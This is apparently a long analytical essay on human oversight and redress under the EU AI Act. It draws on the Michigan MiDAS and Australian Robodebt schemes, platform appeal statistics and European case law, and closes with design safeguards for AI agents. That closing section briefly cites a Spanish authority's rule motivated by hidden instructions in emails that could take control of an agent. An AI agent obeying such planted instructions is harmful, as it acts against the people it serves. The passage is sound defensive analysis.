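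Article 72 requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring, collecting data from deployers and other sources after a system has gone on sale. Under Recital 155, the purpose is to learn from experience, improve the system and take corrective action in time. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the main duties begin for systems listed in Annex III.

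Article 73 sets the most precise deadlines, which are for reporting serious incidents. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report the incident immediately after establishing a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due within 15 days of the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

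The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must inform the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule could frustrate a provider that wants to install a fix within the hour, but without it, the fix might destroy the evidence needed to find other people who were harmed.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that helps authorities identify harmful patterns. The warning is early only for people the system has not yet harmed. The outer deadlines run from when someone becomes aware of the incident, so they do not begin while wrongful refusals go unnoticed, even if that lasts a year.

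It is unclear when this duty begins. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, which has passed. But the postponement described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also covers the rules on which systems are high-risk. Until those rules take effect, it is doubtful whether Article 73 applies to any system.

### Whether these duties are part of Article 14

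Most of these duties are separate from Article 14. The clearest evidence is the text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, which requires monitoring data that let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, including Article 14. Because this monitoring checks compliance with Article 14, a provider can't sensibly claim that it also serves as the human oversight.

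The duties do reinforce Article 14, though. If data from several agencies show that officials who try to cancel a wrong suspension almost always fail because the software locks the file, the provider has good reason to think that its system breaches Article 14. Article 20 then requires it to act immediately.

The deployer's monitoring under Article 26(5) overlaps more with Article 14. Article 14(4)(a) refers to detecting anomalies, which officials often do by looking back over past outputs. If the provider has told the deployer to check a weekly sample, that check serves both articles.

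A practical test is what the reviewer can do with her findings. An analyst who sends monthly statistics to the vendor contributes to post-market monitoring. An official who reviews a sample of suspensions, reverses the wrong ones and can have the system stopped is also using powers listed in Article 14(4). Her review can therefore count towards effective oversight under the lifecycle reading, but under the pre-harm reading it can count only if she opens the file before the harm occurs.

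### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

The AI Act does not apply to Michigan, but the state's experience shows how far the two purposes of later review can diverge. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties. Government Technology reports that MiDAS decided cases, some dating back to 2007, without human backup.

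In August 2015 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone, which protected new claimants. It took another two years to finish reviewing the old cases. The agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and they cover findings that nobody had appealed.

| How the agency made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
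|---|---|---|
| The computer decided alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer started the case and an investigator took it further | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

The fraud allegations involved 49,910 people, including cases that had gone to appeal. The 93% error rate often quoted for MiDAS comes from an earlier batch. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports 20,965 wrong findings among the 22,427 cases in that batch.

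A reversal did not always mean the person owed nothing. The agency said people in most reversed cases had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency had an interest in describing the cases this way, but an innocent mistake still differs greatly from fraud, which carried penalties and sometimes criminal charges.

With an error rate of 85%, a random sample of five computer decisions would almost certainly have contained a wrong one. Reviewers could have found the problem in an afternoon in 2013, but only if they had questioned the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's own rules. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency's interim report on the cases with staff involvement, attributes 72% of the reversals to the agency's practice of averaging people's wages over a whole quarter.

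Suppose a man earns $3,900 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging his earnings over the quarter assigns him $300 for every week, so he appears to have worked while claiming benefits. A reviewer who also averaged his earnings would have confirmed the fraud finding. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

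The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes how long correction took for two claimants. In December 2014 the agency told one of them, Grant Bauserman, that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency seized his tax refund in June 2015. It did not declare its findings void until the end of that September, almost ten months after the first notices, and then returned the money.

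Teddy Broe waited almost 16 months. The agency had sent its notices to an online account he no longer used, and he first objected nine months after the decision. Under a rule like the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, the agency might have deleted them by then.

By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could also seek damages for violations of their right to due process, because they had no other adequate remedy. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), about 3,000 people then shared a $20 million settlement, after waiting nearly nine years. The money could replace seized tax refunds but could not undo the harm of being accused of fraud for years.

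### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. Under the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the government took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's fortnights. It used these averages to calculate whether they had been overpaid benefits and, if so, demanded repayment.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. An error rate like the one for MiDAS would be misleading here, because a debt based only on averaged income had no proper legal basis, even if the amount was right.

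The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, and announced refunds in May 2020. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had warned about the method before the scheme started. It also described tribunal decisions from 2017 that rejected debts based on averaging. These decisions helped the people who had appealed, but the government neither challenged the decisions in court nor changed the scheme, and kept sending similar demands to others. By contrast, the Michigan agency protected new claimants long before it had repaired the old cases.

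The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for Robodebt debts.

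## Explanation, complaint and human review at the affected person's request

The tribunals that rejected Robodebt demands saw only the debts of people who had appealed. Appeals are a form of redress, as are explanations, complaints and human review. Redress can correct a wrong decision and bring out facts that no official would have found in the file, but it starts only when the affected person notices a problem and asks for it.

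### How redress differs from oversight

Suppose an AI system flags a woman's housing benefit and the agency suspends it by mistake. An official who checks suspensions every week might find the error and restore the payment without her doing anything. If the agency relies on her to challenge the decision, she has to open the letter, suspect a mistake, find out where to object and send in her payslips. Even if the law requires the agency to justify its decision, she still has to do most of the work while her benefit is suspended.

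The table compares oversight with the main forms of redress in EU law. Two of them come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

| Route | Who starts it | What happens | Can it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight, Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act | The deployer's staff | They check, override or reverse outputs | Yes |
| Explanation, Article 86 of the AI Act | The affected person | The deployer explains the decision | Not by itself |
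| Complaint to an authority, Article 85 of the AI Act | Anyone | The authority takes the complaint into account | Not necessarily |
| Human intervention, Article 22(3) of the GDPR | The affected person | A human hears the person and looks at the decision again | Yes |
| Internal complaint, Article 20 of the DSA | The platform's user | The platform reviews its own decision | Yes |
| Out-of-court settlement, Article 21 of the DSA | The platform's user | An independent body gives its view | Only if the platform follows it |

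The same person can carry out both oversight and redress. A caseworker who reads the woman's complaint and restores her payment may be using the power, required by Article 14(4)(d), to reverse an output. But the caseworker opens the file only if the woman complains.

### The right to an explanation under Article 86

*Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, gives people a right to an explanation under several conditions, one of which is that the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. That would include the benefits system. The article excludes critical infrastructure, so a household that loses its heating because of an AI system's error can't rely on it. It also doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a product, such as AI in a surgical robot.

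The deployer must have taken the decision "on the basis of" the system's output, but the decision need not have been fully automated. The right therefore also covers a suspension that a caseworker approved after reading the system's flag.

The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Since the harm condition depends on the person's own view, the woman apparently doesn't have to prove harm before she gets an explanation.

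The agency, as the deployer, then has to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It might tell the claimant that the software flagged her claim because tax records showed a second employer, that a caseworker confirmed the flag without contacting the employer, and that her recorded income was therefore above the limit. If she left the second job in March, she would then know what to dispute. An answer such as "our systems identified an irregularity" would not give her that information.

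The right in Article 86 has two exceptions. EU or national law can restrict it, for example to protect a police investigation, as long as the restriction complies with EU law. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on automated decisions, expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains a similar right. The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions without real human involvement, so Article 86 adds most where a person took part in the decision, which is common in systems with human oversight.

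Article 86 does not require the agency to reconsider the decision, let a human review it or reply by a certain date, so the woman needs some other law to get her payment back. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) similarly describes an explanation as often needed before claiming compensation or going to court.

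### Whether Article 86 already applies

The Digital Omnibus left the AI Act's general application date at 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte stresses in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on the wording reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it has applied since August 2026.

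The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part, which creates the same difficulty here as for the duty to report serious incidents. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk under Annex III until 2 December 2027, so there is nothing to explain before then. The woman could reply that Annex III already lists systems like the agency's, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 too. Both arguments are plausible.

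From December 2027, Article 26(11) will require deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Until then, someone may have a right to an explanation without knowing that AI was involved.

### Complaints to a market surveillance authority

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, one of the national bodies that enforce the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, notes that companies and other organisations can complain too, and that complainants don't need a specific interest in the case. A tenants' association could complain about the benefits system even if the agency never suspended any payments to the association itself. The right covers any infringement of the Act, so people can already use it against practices that the Act bans.

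The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures, but it does not have to decide whether the woman should get her benefit. If it finds that the system breaches the Act, Article 79 requires it to order the provider or deployer to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. This protects future claimants but doesn't restore a past payment. A wrong decision often involves no breach, because even a system that meets every requirement makes mistakes.

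The legislators evidently expected people to settle their individual cases under other laws. According to the European Commission's *Recital 170* page, EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people harmed by AI systems, and the complaint is in addition to these.

A complaint may still help someone who goes to court. If a woman suspects that a system discriminates against single mothers, she can hardly prove it from her own file. Under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the system's documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documentation isn't enough, they can ask the authority to organise a technical test. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, act on Article 85 complaints about the systems it supervises directly.

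### Human intervention under the GDPR

Article 22(3) of the GDPR goes further than either of these rights. If an organisation makes a solely automated decision because a contract requires it or the person consented, the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, as in much of the welfare system, that law must contain suitable safeguards. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who describes the result as a kind of due process for algorithms, with a right to be heard.

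The GDPR leaves much of this open. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) notes that legal scholars have called the right to contest "barely articulated". For instance, the regulation doesn't specify whether the reviewer must be independent of the team that runs the system.

Article 12 of the GDPR gives the organisation a month to tell the person what it has done about the request, and two more months if the request is complex. In the earlier example of benefit suspensions, a household suffered an irreversible loss after 21 days without money, so an agency could meet the GDPR deadline and still respond too late to prevent that loss.

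The right to human review also depends on how much a human contributed to the original decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if she does more than rubber-stamp the recommendation. The SCHUFA judgment narrowed this gap for scores that lenders draw on strongly, but did not close it. An applicant can therefore lose the right to human review after a decision because a human took part in making it, even if that person overlooked a mistake.

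### What the explanation has to contain

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) argues that the right to contest a decision presupposes an explanation detailed enough for the person to understand the reasons, rules and logic behind it. The GDPR's binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, while the phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in a recital. For years this let companies argue that a general description was enough.

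The Court of Justice settled much of this dispute in February 2025, in Case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet indicated that the customer was not creditworthy enough. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into that result. A complicated formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

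The Court also limited the use of trade secrets, which SCHUFA had relied on to withhold its weightings. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law can't rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved.

An explanation of how different data would have changed the result is more useful for some challenges than for others. Suppose the customer learns that they would have passed with an income of €1,500 instead of the recorded €1,200. If they earn €1,600, they can show that the record is wrong. If they do earn €1,200, they know what to change before applying again, but not whether the cut-off was fair. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes a similar distinction, defining contestability as providing information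 that a person can use to demand that a past decision be revoked. It notes that information about the model's uncertainty may help with this, even though it isn't really an explanation. A credit agency that discloses only what would have led to a better score may therefore help people improve their chances next time without giving them grounds to challenge the refusal.

### The British reform

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Under the old rule, an organisation needed a contract, a legal authorisation or explicit consent before it could let software alone take a significant decision about someone. It can now generally do so if it gives people information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions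 that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

The Act also treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a company can't avoid the safeguards by having someone sign the output.

The reform relies more on protection after the decision. Its supporters can fairly say that the old rule protected people less than it seemed to, because a company could often rely on a contract or a ticked consent box. Relying on later safeguards may be reasonable for a refused store card, because the applicant can wait for a human to review the refusal. It is still much harder to defend when the decision affects a family's main income, because the payment may stop before the family can use the safeguards.

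### Content moderation as a test of redress

Online platforms provide the largest body of evidence on how redress works. Article 14 generally does not apply to content moderation, because Annex III doesn't list it. The complaints also concern decisions by human moderators as well as by software. But like a large benefits agency, the platforms make far too many decisions for people to approve each one.

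Suppose a platform deletes a baker's video. Under Article 17 of the DSA, the platform has to tell her how she can challenge the deletion. Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform can't leave the decision on her complaint to software alone, and if she shows that the deletion was wrong, the platform has to reverse it without undue delay.

Under Article 21 of the DSA, she can also go to an independent settlement body. Hughes (2026) explains in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* that these bodies charge users nothing or a nominal fee, and that platforms must engage with them but don't have to follow their decisions. Hughes runs one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe.

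According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog analysis of the very large platforms' own reports, found 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome in the second half of 2025. The platforms fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of those decisions, or 39.1%. The two percentages cover different periods and were calculated differently, so they don't prove that reversals are becoming more common. The table shows how much the services in the blog's analysis differed.

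| Service | Complaints, second half of 2025 | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not reported |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |

YouTube's low rate could mean that its first decisions were good, that its reviewers were unwilling to admit mistakes, or that many complaints were baseless. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in the same six months, which is some evidence for the last explanation. But YouTube decided which complaints were unfounded, and the threat of suspension may discourage people with good cases from complaining.

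### Very few people go further

In those six months, users took only 14,989 disputes to settlement bodies, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms had decided. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes and found against the platform in 85.5% of them.

This percentage overstates how often the platforms were wrong, because a settlement body may rule for the user when the platform doesn't send it the content. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures for User Rights, a settlement body in Berlin. In cases where the platform should have supplied the restricted content, User Rights made 66% of its decisions on the basis of missing information, almost all of them for the user. When it did a substantive legal review, it disagreed with the platform in 72.1% of cases. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed in 59% of the cases in which it could see the content.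 Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their three co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success, but they report its weaknesses in detail.

Winning a dispute does not necessarily get a post restored. At TikTok, the content ended up as User Rights had recommended in almost 90% of cases, but at Meta's platforms in only about 13%. Eder and colleagues also report User Rights' figures for how often users got what they had asked for, including cases in which the platform gave in early: 69% at TikTok and below 7% at Meta's platforms.

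Many users probably don't know that settlement bodies exist. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* quotes Appeals Centre Europe calling them "Europe's best-kept-secret". Awareness may be growing, since the centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Users who do find a settlement body often bring cases it can't accept. User Rights rejected 4,281 of its 8,749 cases as inadmissible, about half of those because they seemed to fall outside Article 21.

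### What reversal rates leave out

A reversal rate is based only on the people who complained, so it reveals very little about everyone else. Suppose a platform deletes a million posts, 10,000 users complain and the platform restores 4,000 posts. The reversal rate is 40%, but the complaints cover only 1% of the deleted posts.

If most of the other 990,000 users stayed silent because they knew they had broken the rules, perhaps 1% of the deletions, or 9,900 posts, were wrong. If most never saw the notice, the share may have been the same as among the complainants, which would be 396,000 posts. The platform would publish the same 40% in both cases.

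Neither a high reversal rate nor a low number of complaints therefore proves how often a system makes mistakes. A benefits agency, for example, can't treat a small number of appeals as evidence of accuracy, because people who receive a wrong decision may never appeal. To find out how accurate the system is, someone has to review a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

### Whether redress can make up for missing oversight

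The case for relying on redress is strongest where affected people know something the agency doesn't. For example, a careful official may approve a suspension because a claimant missed three appointments. If the file doesn't show that he was in hospital, a second official would probably approve it too, but the claimant can correct the mistake with one letter.

Redress also imposes little burden if few decisions are wrong and people can easily wait for a correction, as with the refused credit card application in the Commission's White Paper.

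But redress works only if every step succeeds. Suppose 70% of wronged claimants read the letter, half of those readers suspect a mistake, half of those who suspect one complain, and reviewers uphold 80% of the complaints. Only 14 of every 100 wronged claimants would then get their money back. Even if training eliminated reviewers' mistakes, the figure would rise only to 17.5.

Redress alone is also a poor fit for the AI Act. Articles 14 and 26 assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to intervene. An agency that waits for complaints relies on claimants to find errors, although they have no training and can't see how the system works. On the pre-harm reading, complaints count only if someone can deal with them before the harm occurs, for example when the agency announces a suspension a month in advance. On the lifecycle reading, complaints can be one of several measures,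 but they can't be the only one unless nearly everyone affected is likely to complain in time, and the evidence from content moderation gives little reason to expect that.

Complaints can still improve oversight. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could use settlement bodies' reasoning to adjust the thresholds of their automated systems. Someone would have to look beyond the outcome of each case, which the Australian government failed to do with the Robodebt rulings. An agency that learns only from complaints may also spend its time fixing faults that affect its most persistent claimants and neglect those that affect people who don't complain.

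### The right to be heard

One argument for redress, apart from finding errors, is that people are entitled to take part in decisions about their own lives. On this view, a decision-maker owes them a hearing, which has value even if the reviewer confirms the result. Even if a system made no errors, many people would object to losing a benefit or a university place without being able to put their case to anyone.

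Corrêa and colleagues connect this with empathy. In their example, a teacher who talks to a student with consistently poor marks might learn that she has a learning disability or looks after her siblings, and could then offer her more time or another form of assessment. The marks were correct, so no check of the grading software would have found anything wrong.

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, supports the same division of labour on practical grounds. In *Human in the loop*, Leiden University's summary of her work, she argues that people are not very good at checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs but can provide the "ear" to which affected people are entitled. Human reviewers may therefore be useful for hearing people who seek redress, even where software is better at the calculation. She also warns against using a human in the loop as an excuse to reduce other safeguards.

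But a hearing means little if the person who listens can't change the outcome. The argument from dignity also doesn't really justify waiting until after the decision. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people who deal with EU institutions the right to be heard before an institution takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely. It does not bind national benefits agencies directly, but the reason behind it applies to them too. A claimant is better off explaining herself before the agency stops her payment than trying to get it back afterwards.

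The more serious objection is that redress protects people who know about it, understand the decision and persist, and these may not be the people the system treats worst. In the earlier example, a system wrongly refused 80 of 8,000 native speakers (1%) and 80 of 2,000 other applicants (4%). Suppose 30% of the wrongly refused native speakers complain successfully, but only 10% of the others do, because they find the letter harder to understand. The error rates fall to 0.7% and 3.6%. Although every successful complaint corrected a real mistake, the other applicants are now about five times as likely as native speakers to be left with a wrong refusal, up from four times.

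An agency can reduce this inequality by sending clear letters in several languages, offering help by telephone, or letting advice centres complain for their clients. It can do more by checking other files for the same mistake whenever a complaint succeeds, including the files of people who never complained.

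## Decisions with immediate or irreversible effects

How much a later review can achieve depends on two separate things, how quickly an output takes effect and whether anyone can undo that effect. When a successful complaint leads an agency to other wrongly refused payments, it can usually pay those people what they missed, but a later review cannot undo a night someone spent in a police cell because of a false match. In some situations, delaying an output for review also causes harm.

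### Four kinds of decision

The table separates four cases. The AI Act does not sort decisions this way, so the columns on the two readings of Article 14 are analysis, not settled law.

| Case | Example | Pre-harm reading | Lifecycle reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate but reversible | A bank's system blocks a card | Someone must be able to lift the block before it causes real harm | An immediate block with a quick review is enough |
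| Slow but irreversible | A system ranks a child too low for a school place | Someone must be able to correct the ranking while places remain | Much the same, because an earlier review costs little |
| Immediate and irreversible | The police arrest the wrong person, or a system erases the only copy of a record | Someone must be able to stop the output before it takes effect | The mix must include a strong safeguard before the effect |
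| Waiting is dangerous | Emergency braking, or triage in a hospital | Someone must be able to override the system where time allows, and limits must cover the rest | The system may act at once within limits, with an override and later review |

Suppose a bank's software blocks a customer's card on a Saturday evening because a payment looks like fraud. Article 14 would probably not apply, since the Act's entry on creditworthiness excludes fraud detection, but the case illustrates oversight after a decision takes effect. The block has to be immediate, because a thief could empty the account while an employee reviewed the file. Both readings can accept this if an employee is available to lift the block within minutes of the customer's call. If the fraud team works only on weekdays, the customer may be stranded abroad until Monday, so a block that is reversible in principle can still cause irreversible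 harm if it lasts long enough.

School admissions move much more slowly. If a system wrongly ranks a child in March, an official who notices in May can still offer a place if the school has one left. By October the child has started at another school. England had a similar problem in 2020, with a statistical formula rather than AI. After cancelling exams because of the pandemic, the authorities used the formula to adjust the grades teachers had proposed for school leavers. The government abandoned it four days after the results came out, but some popular university courses were already full, and universities asked some students to start a year later.

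In slow cases like these, the two readings hardly differ. A review after the ranking satisfies the pre-harm reading as long as it comes before the places run out. Under the lifecycle reading, an admissions office with months to spare can't easily justify waiting until October. The school could also keep a few places free until the review is over, which would leave more time for a correction to help.

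An arrest leaves no such period. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after face recognition software wrongly matched him to footage of a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. In 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop arresting people based solely on face recognition results. The new policy may protect others, but the later review could bring Williams only compensation. Even the lifecycle reading needs a safeguard before the arrest, such as the Act's two-person check of biometric matches, because no later measure reduces the risk to the person arrested.

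Engineers can usually make the deletion of a record reversible. If the system archives a file for 30 days before erasing it, officials have that time to notice a mistake. A provider should therefore ask whether it can make an effect reversible before it asks who should approve it.

The last case is the hardest for the pre-harm reading. The Act classes systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. If a nurse had to approve every ranking before it took effect, patients would wait for the nurse as well as the doctor. A hospital could instead let the system move patients up the queue immediately and require a nurse to confirm any move down. Moving a patient down by mistake can be fatal, whereas moving one up by mistake makes everyone that patient overtakes wait a little longer.

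With emergency braking, as in the Tempe crash, a person may have no time to act. Supporters of the pre-harm reading could then count a limit that someone set months earlier as intervention before harm. They would no longer require that a human be able to stop the particular output, so their position would differ little from the lifecycle reading. That is clearly better than keeping the requirement, which would force them to reject automatic brakes that save lives.

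### When European courts require a decision to wait

European judges have long dealt with a similar timing question when a state wants to remove someone from its territory. An appeal has "suspensive effect" if the authorities may not carry out the removal until a court has ruled. Without it, someone could win an appeal after being sent back to the country where they faced torture.

Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an effective remedy. In *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007), France had refused entry to an Eritrean journalist who asked for asylum at a Paris airport. He could ask an urgent applications judge to intervene, but his request did not by itself stop his removal. The European Court of Human Rights held that a person with an arguable claim of a risk of torture or ill-treatment must have a remedy that automatically suspends removal, because the harm would be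 irreversible. It found a violation although France had never sent him back and had by then recognised him as a refugee. The Court had already held in *Čonka v. Belgium* (2002) that an administrative practice of waiting for the judge could not replace a guarantee of suspension.

The requirement is narrower for other rights. *De Souza Ribeiro v. France* (2012) concerned a young Brazilian who had lived in French Guiana since childhood. The authorities deported him less than an hour after he applied to a court, which later found the removal order unlawful. The European Court of Human Rights did not require automatic suspension of removal for interference with private and family life. It still found a violation, because the rushed deportation had made his remedies useless in practice.

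The Court of Justice of the EU has developed similar rules from the Charter of Fundamental Rights and EU law on returning migrants. In *Abdida* (2014), about a seriously ill man in Belgium, it held that an appeal must suspend removal where the removal could expose someone to a serious risk of a grave and irreversible decline in health. Belgium also had to meet his basic needs as far as possible while removal was suspended, so that he could receive essential treatment.

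*Gnandi* (2018) allowed a state to issue a return decision as soon as it had rejected an asylum application, but only if the decision's legal effects were suspended while the person could still appeal and until the court had ruled on any appeal. Later that year, the Court held in *X v Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* that EU law does not require a second level of appeal to suspend removal automatically, so one effective examination before removal is enough.

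Outside such cases, suspension is the exception. Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, challenging a measure in the EU courts does not suspend it, though the courts can order suspension. The applicant must show a plausible case and an urgent need to avoid "serious and irreparable" damage, and the judge also weighs the competing interests. Financial loss normally fails this test because money can compensate for it later. The courts make exceptions, for example where the loss would bankrupt a company or leave a person unable to pay for basic needs. A person whose benefit has been suspended could fall within the last exception, even though the agency can later repay the benefit in full.

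### How far this carries over to Article 14

Both bodies of law require effectiveness, and Article 14 expressly aims to protect fundamental rights. The removal cases support the view that a power to correct a decision may not be effective if it can be used only after irreversible harm. Under *Gebremedhin*, a missing safeguard can be a defect even if nobody has yet suffered. *De Souza Ribeiro* is a reason not to count powers that exist only on paper. An official who is entitled to cancel a suspension but receives the file too late to read it is in a similar position to the judge in Cayenne.

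*Gnandi* offers the closest model for design because it separates a decision from its effect. An authority may decide, but the decision must not change the person's position yet. The five-day hold on benefit suspensions in the earlier example works similarly.

However, a suspensive appeal is a form of redress and helps only people who appeal. The cases therefore support suspending a decision when someone complains more strongly than they support a human check of every output. They also bind states, while many providers and deployers are private companies. An authority that uses AI to examine asylum applications would have to comply with the rulings regardless of how a court interprets Article 14.

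The strict rule also covers only a few very serious harms, such as torture, and even the loss of family life does not automatically trigger it. A refused loan is far less serious. A state can also usually let someone stay in the country for another month without endangering anyone, but a hospital can't delay triage that long. EU asylum law specifies when people may stay during an appeal, while Article 14 has no comparable provision.

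The analogy is therefore a strong argument against relying on later review when someone could lose their life, health or liberty through an error and a delay would be safe, but it gives little support to a rule that all high-risk decisions must wait for human review.

### AI agents that send, pay or delete

An AI agent can make all four kinds of decision in a single task. Within a minute, it may read a file, draft a letter, send it, redirect a payment and delete an apparent duplicate. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that two traditional tools, the emergency stop and the rollback, might not work here. Stopping the agent does not recall a letter it has sent, and a rollback may be impossible after a consequential and irreversible action.

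*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents ask for confirmation before high-impact actions, that users have undo functions, and that a pending confirmation delay only the steps that depend on it.

Suppose an AI agent in a housing benefit office learns that a claimant has moved. It plans to request the new lease, calculate the new rent, stop the old payment and write to the claimant that the payment has stopped. Only stopping the payment needs an official's confirmation. The letter has to wait for that step, but the agent can request the lease and calculate the rent in the meantime. The office loses less time than if the whole task stopped, so it has less reason to switch the confirmation off. But software can miss a dependency. If the old landlord learns from the lease request that the tenancy is over, the agent has already caused an effect that the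 official was supposed to decide on.

An undo function also reverses less than its name implies. Some email programs have an "undo send" button that works only because the program waits a few seconds before sending. Once the message has arrived, the sender can only ask the recipient to ignore it. An instant bank transfer in euros normally arrives within ten seconds, and the payer generally can't revoke it, so getting the money back depends on the recipient. The provider therefore has to list every action the agent can take outside its own software and find out which ones can be reversed. Nannini and colleagues consider the provider's most basic compliance task to be an inventory of external actions and the data, systems and people they affect.

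They also report a rule of thumb from the AEPD, the Spanish data protection authority. Without human oversight, an agent should not combine processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data, and taking autonomous action that affects individuals. An agent that reads emails from strangers and has access to claimants' files could therefore draft a decision but not carry it out alone. The rule addresses the danger that someone hides instructions in an email to take control of the agent. It does not prevent ordinary mistakes by an agent that works only with trusted documents.

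### Delayed execution and staged effects

Like confirmation, delayed execution and staged effects can create time for review. With delayed execution, an action goes ahead after a fixed period unless someone cancels it. In the timing model above, this lengthens W1, the time until the output takes effect. With staged effects, the system carries out a small or reversible part of the action first and the rest later. An agent might archive a file before erasing it, or suspend 50 payments and leave the other 950 until officials have checked the first batch.

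The table shows how the housing benefit office could combine these methods for an agent that takes 400 actions a day (the numbers are invented).

| Action | Number per day | Can anyone undo it? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read documents and draft letters | 340 | Little to undo | The agent proceeds and logs the action |
| Send letters by email | 40 | No, though a correction can follow | Delay of 30 minutes, during which an official can cancel |
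| Delete duplicate files | 12 | Yes, for 30 days | Archive first, erase later |
| Stop or redirect a payment | 8 | Only partly | An official must confirm |

If officials spent two minutes on each of the 400 actions, they would need more than 13 hours a day. Spending ten minutes on each of the eight payment changes would take 80 minutes and give them time to open each claimant's file.

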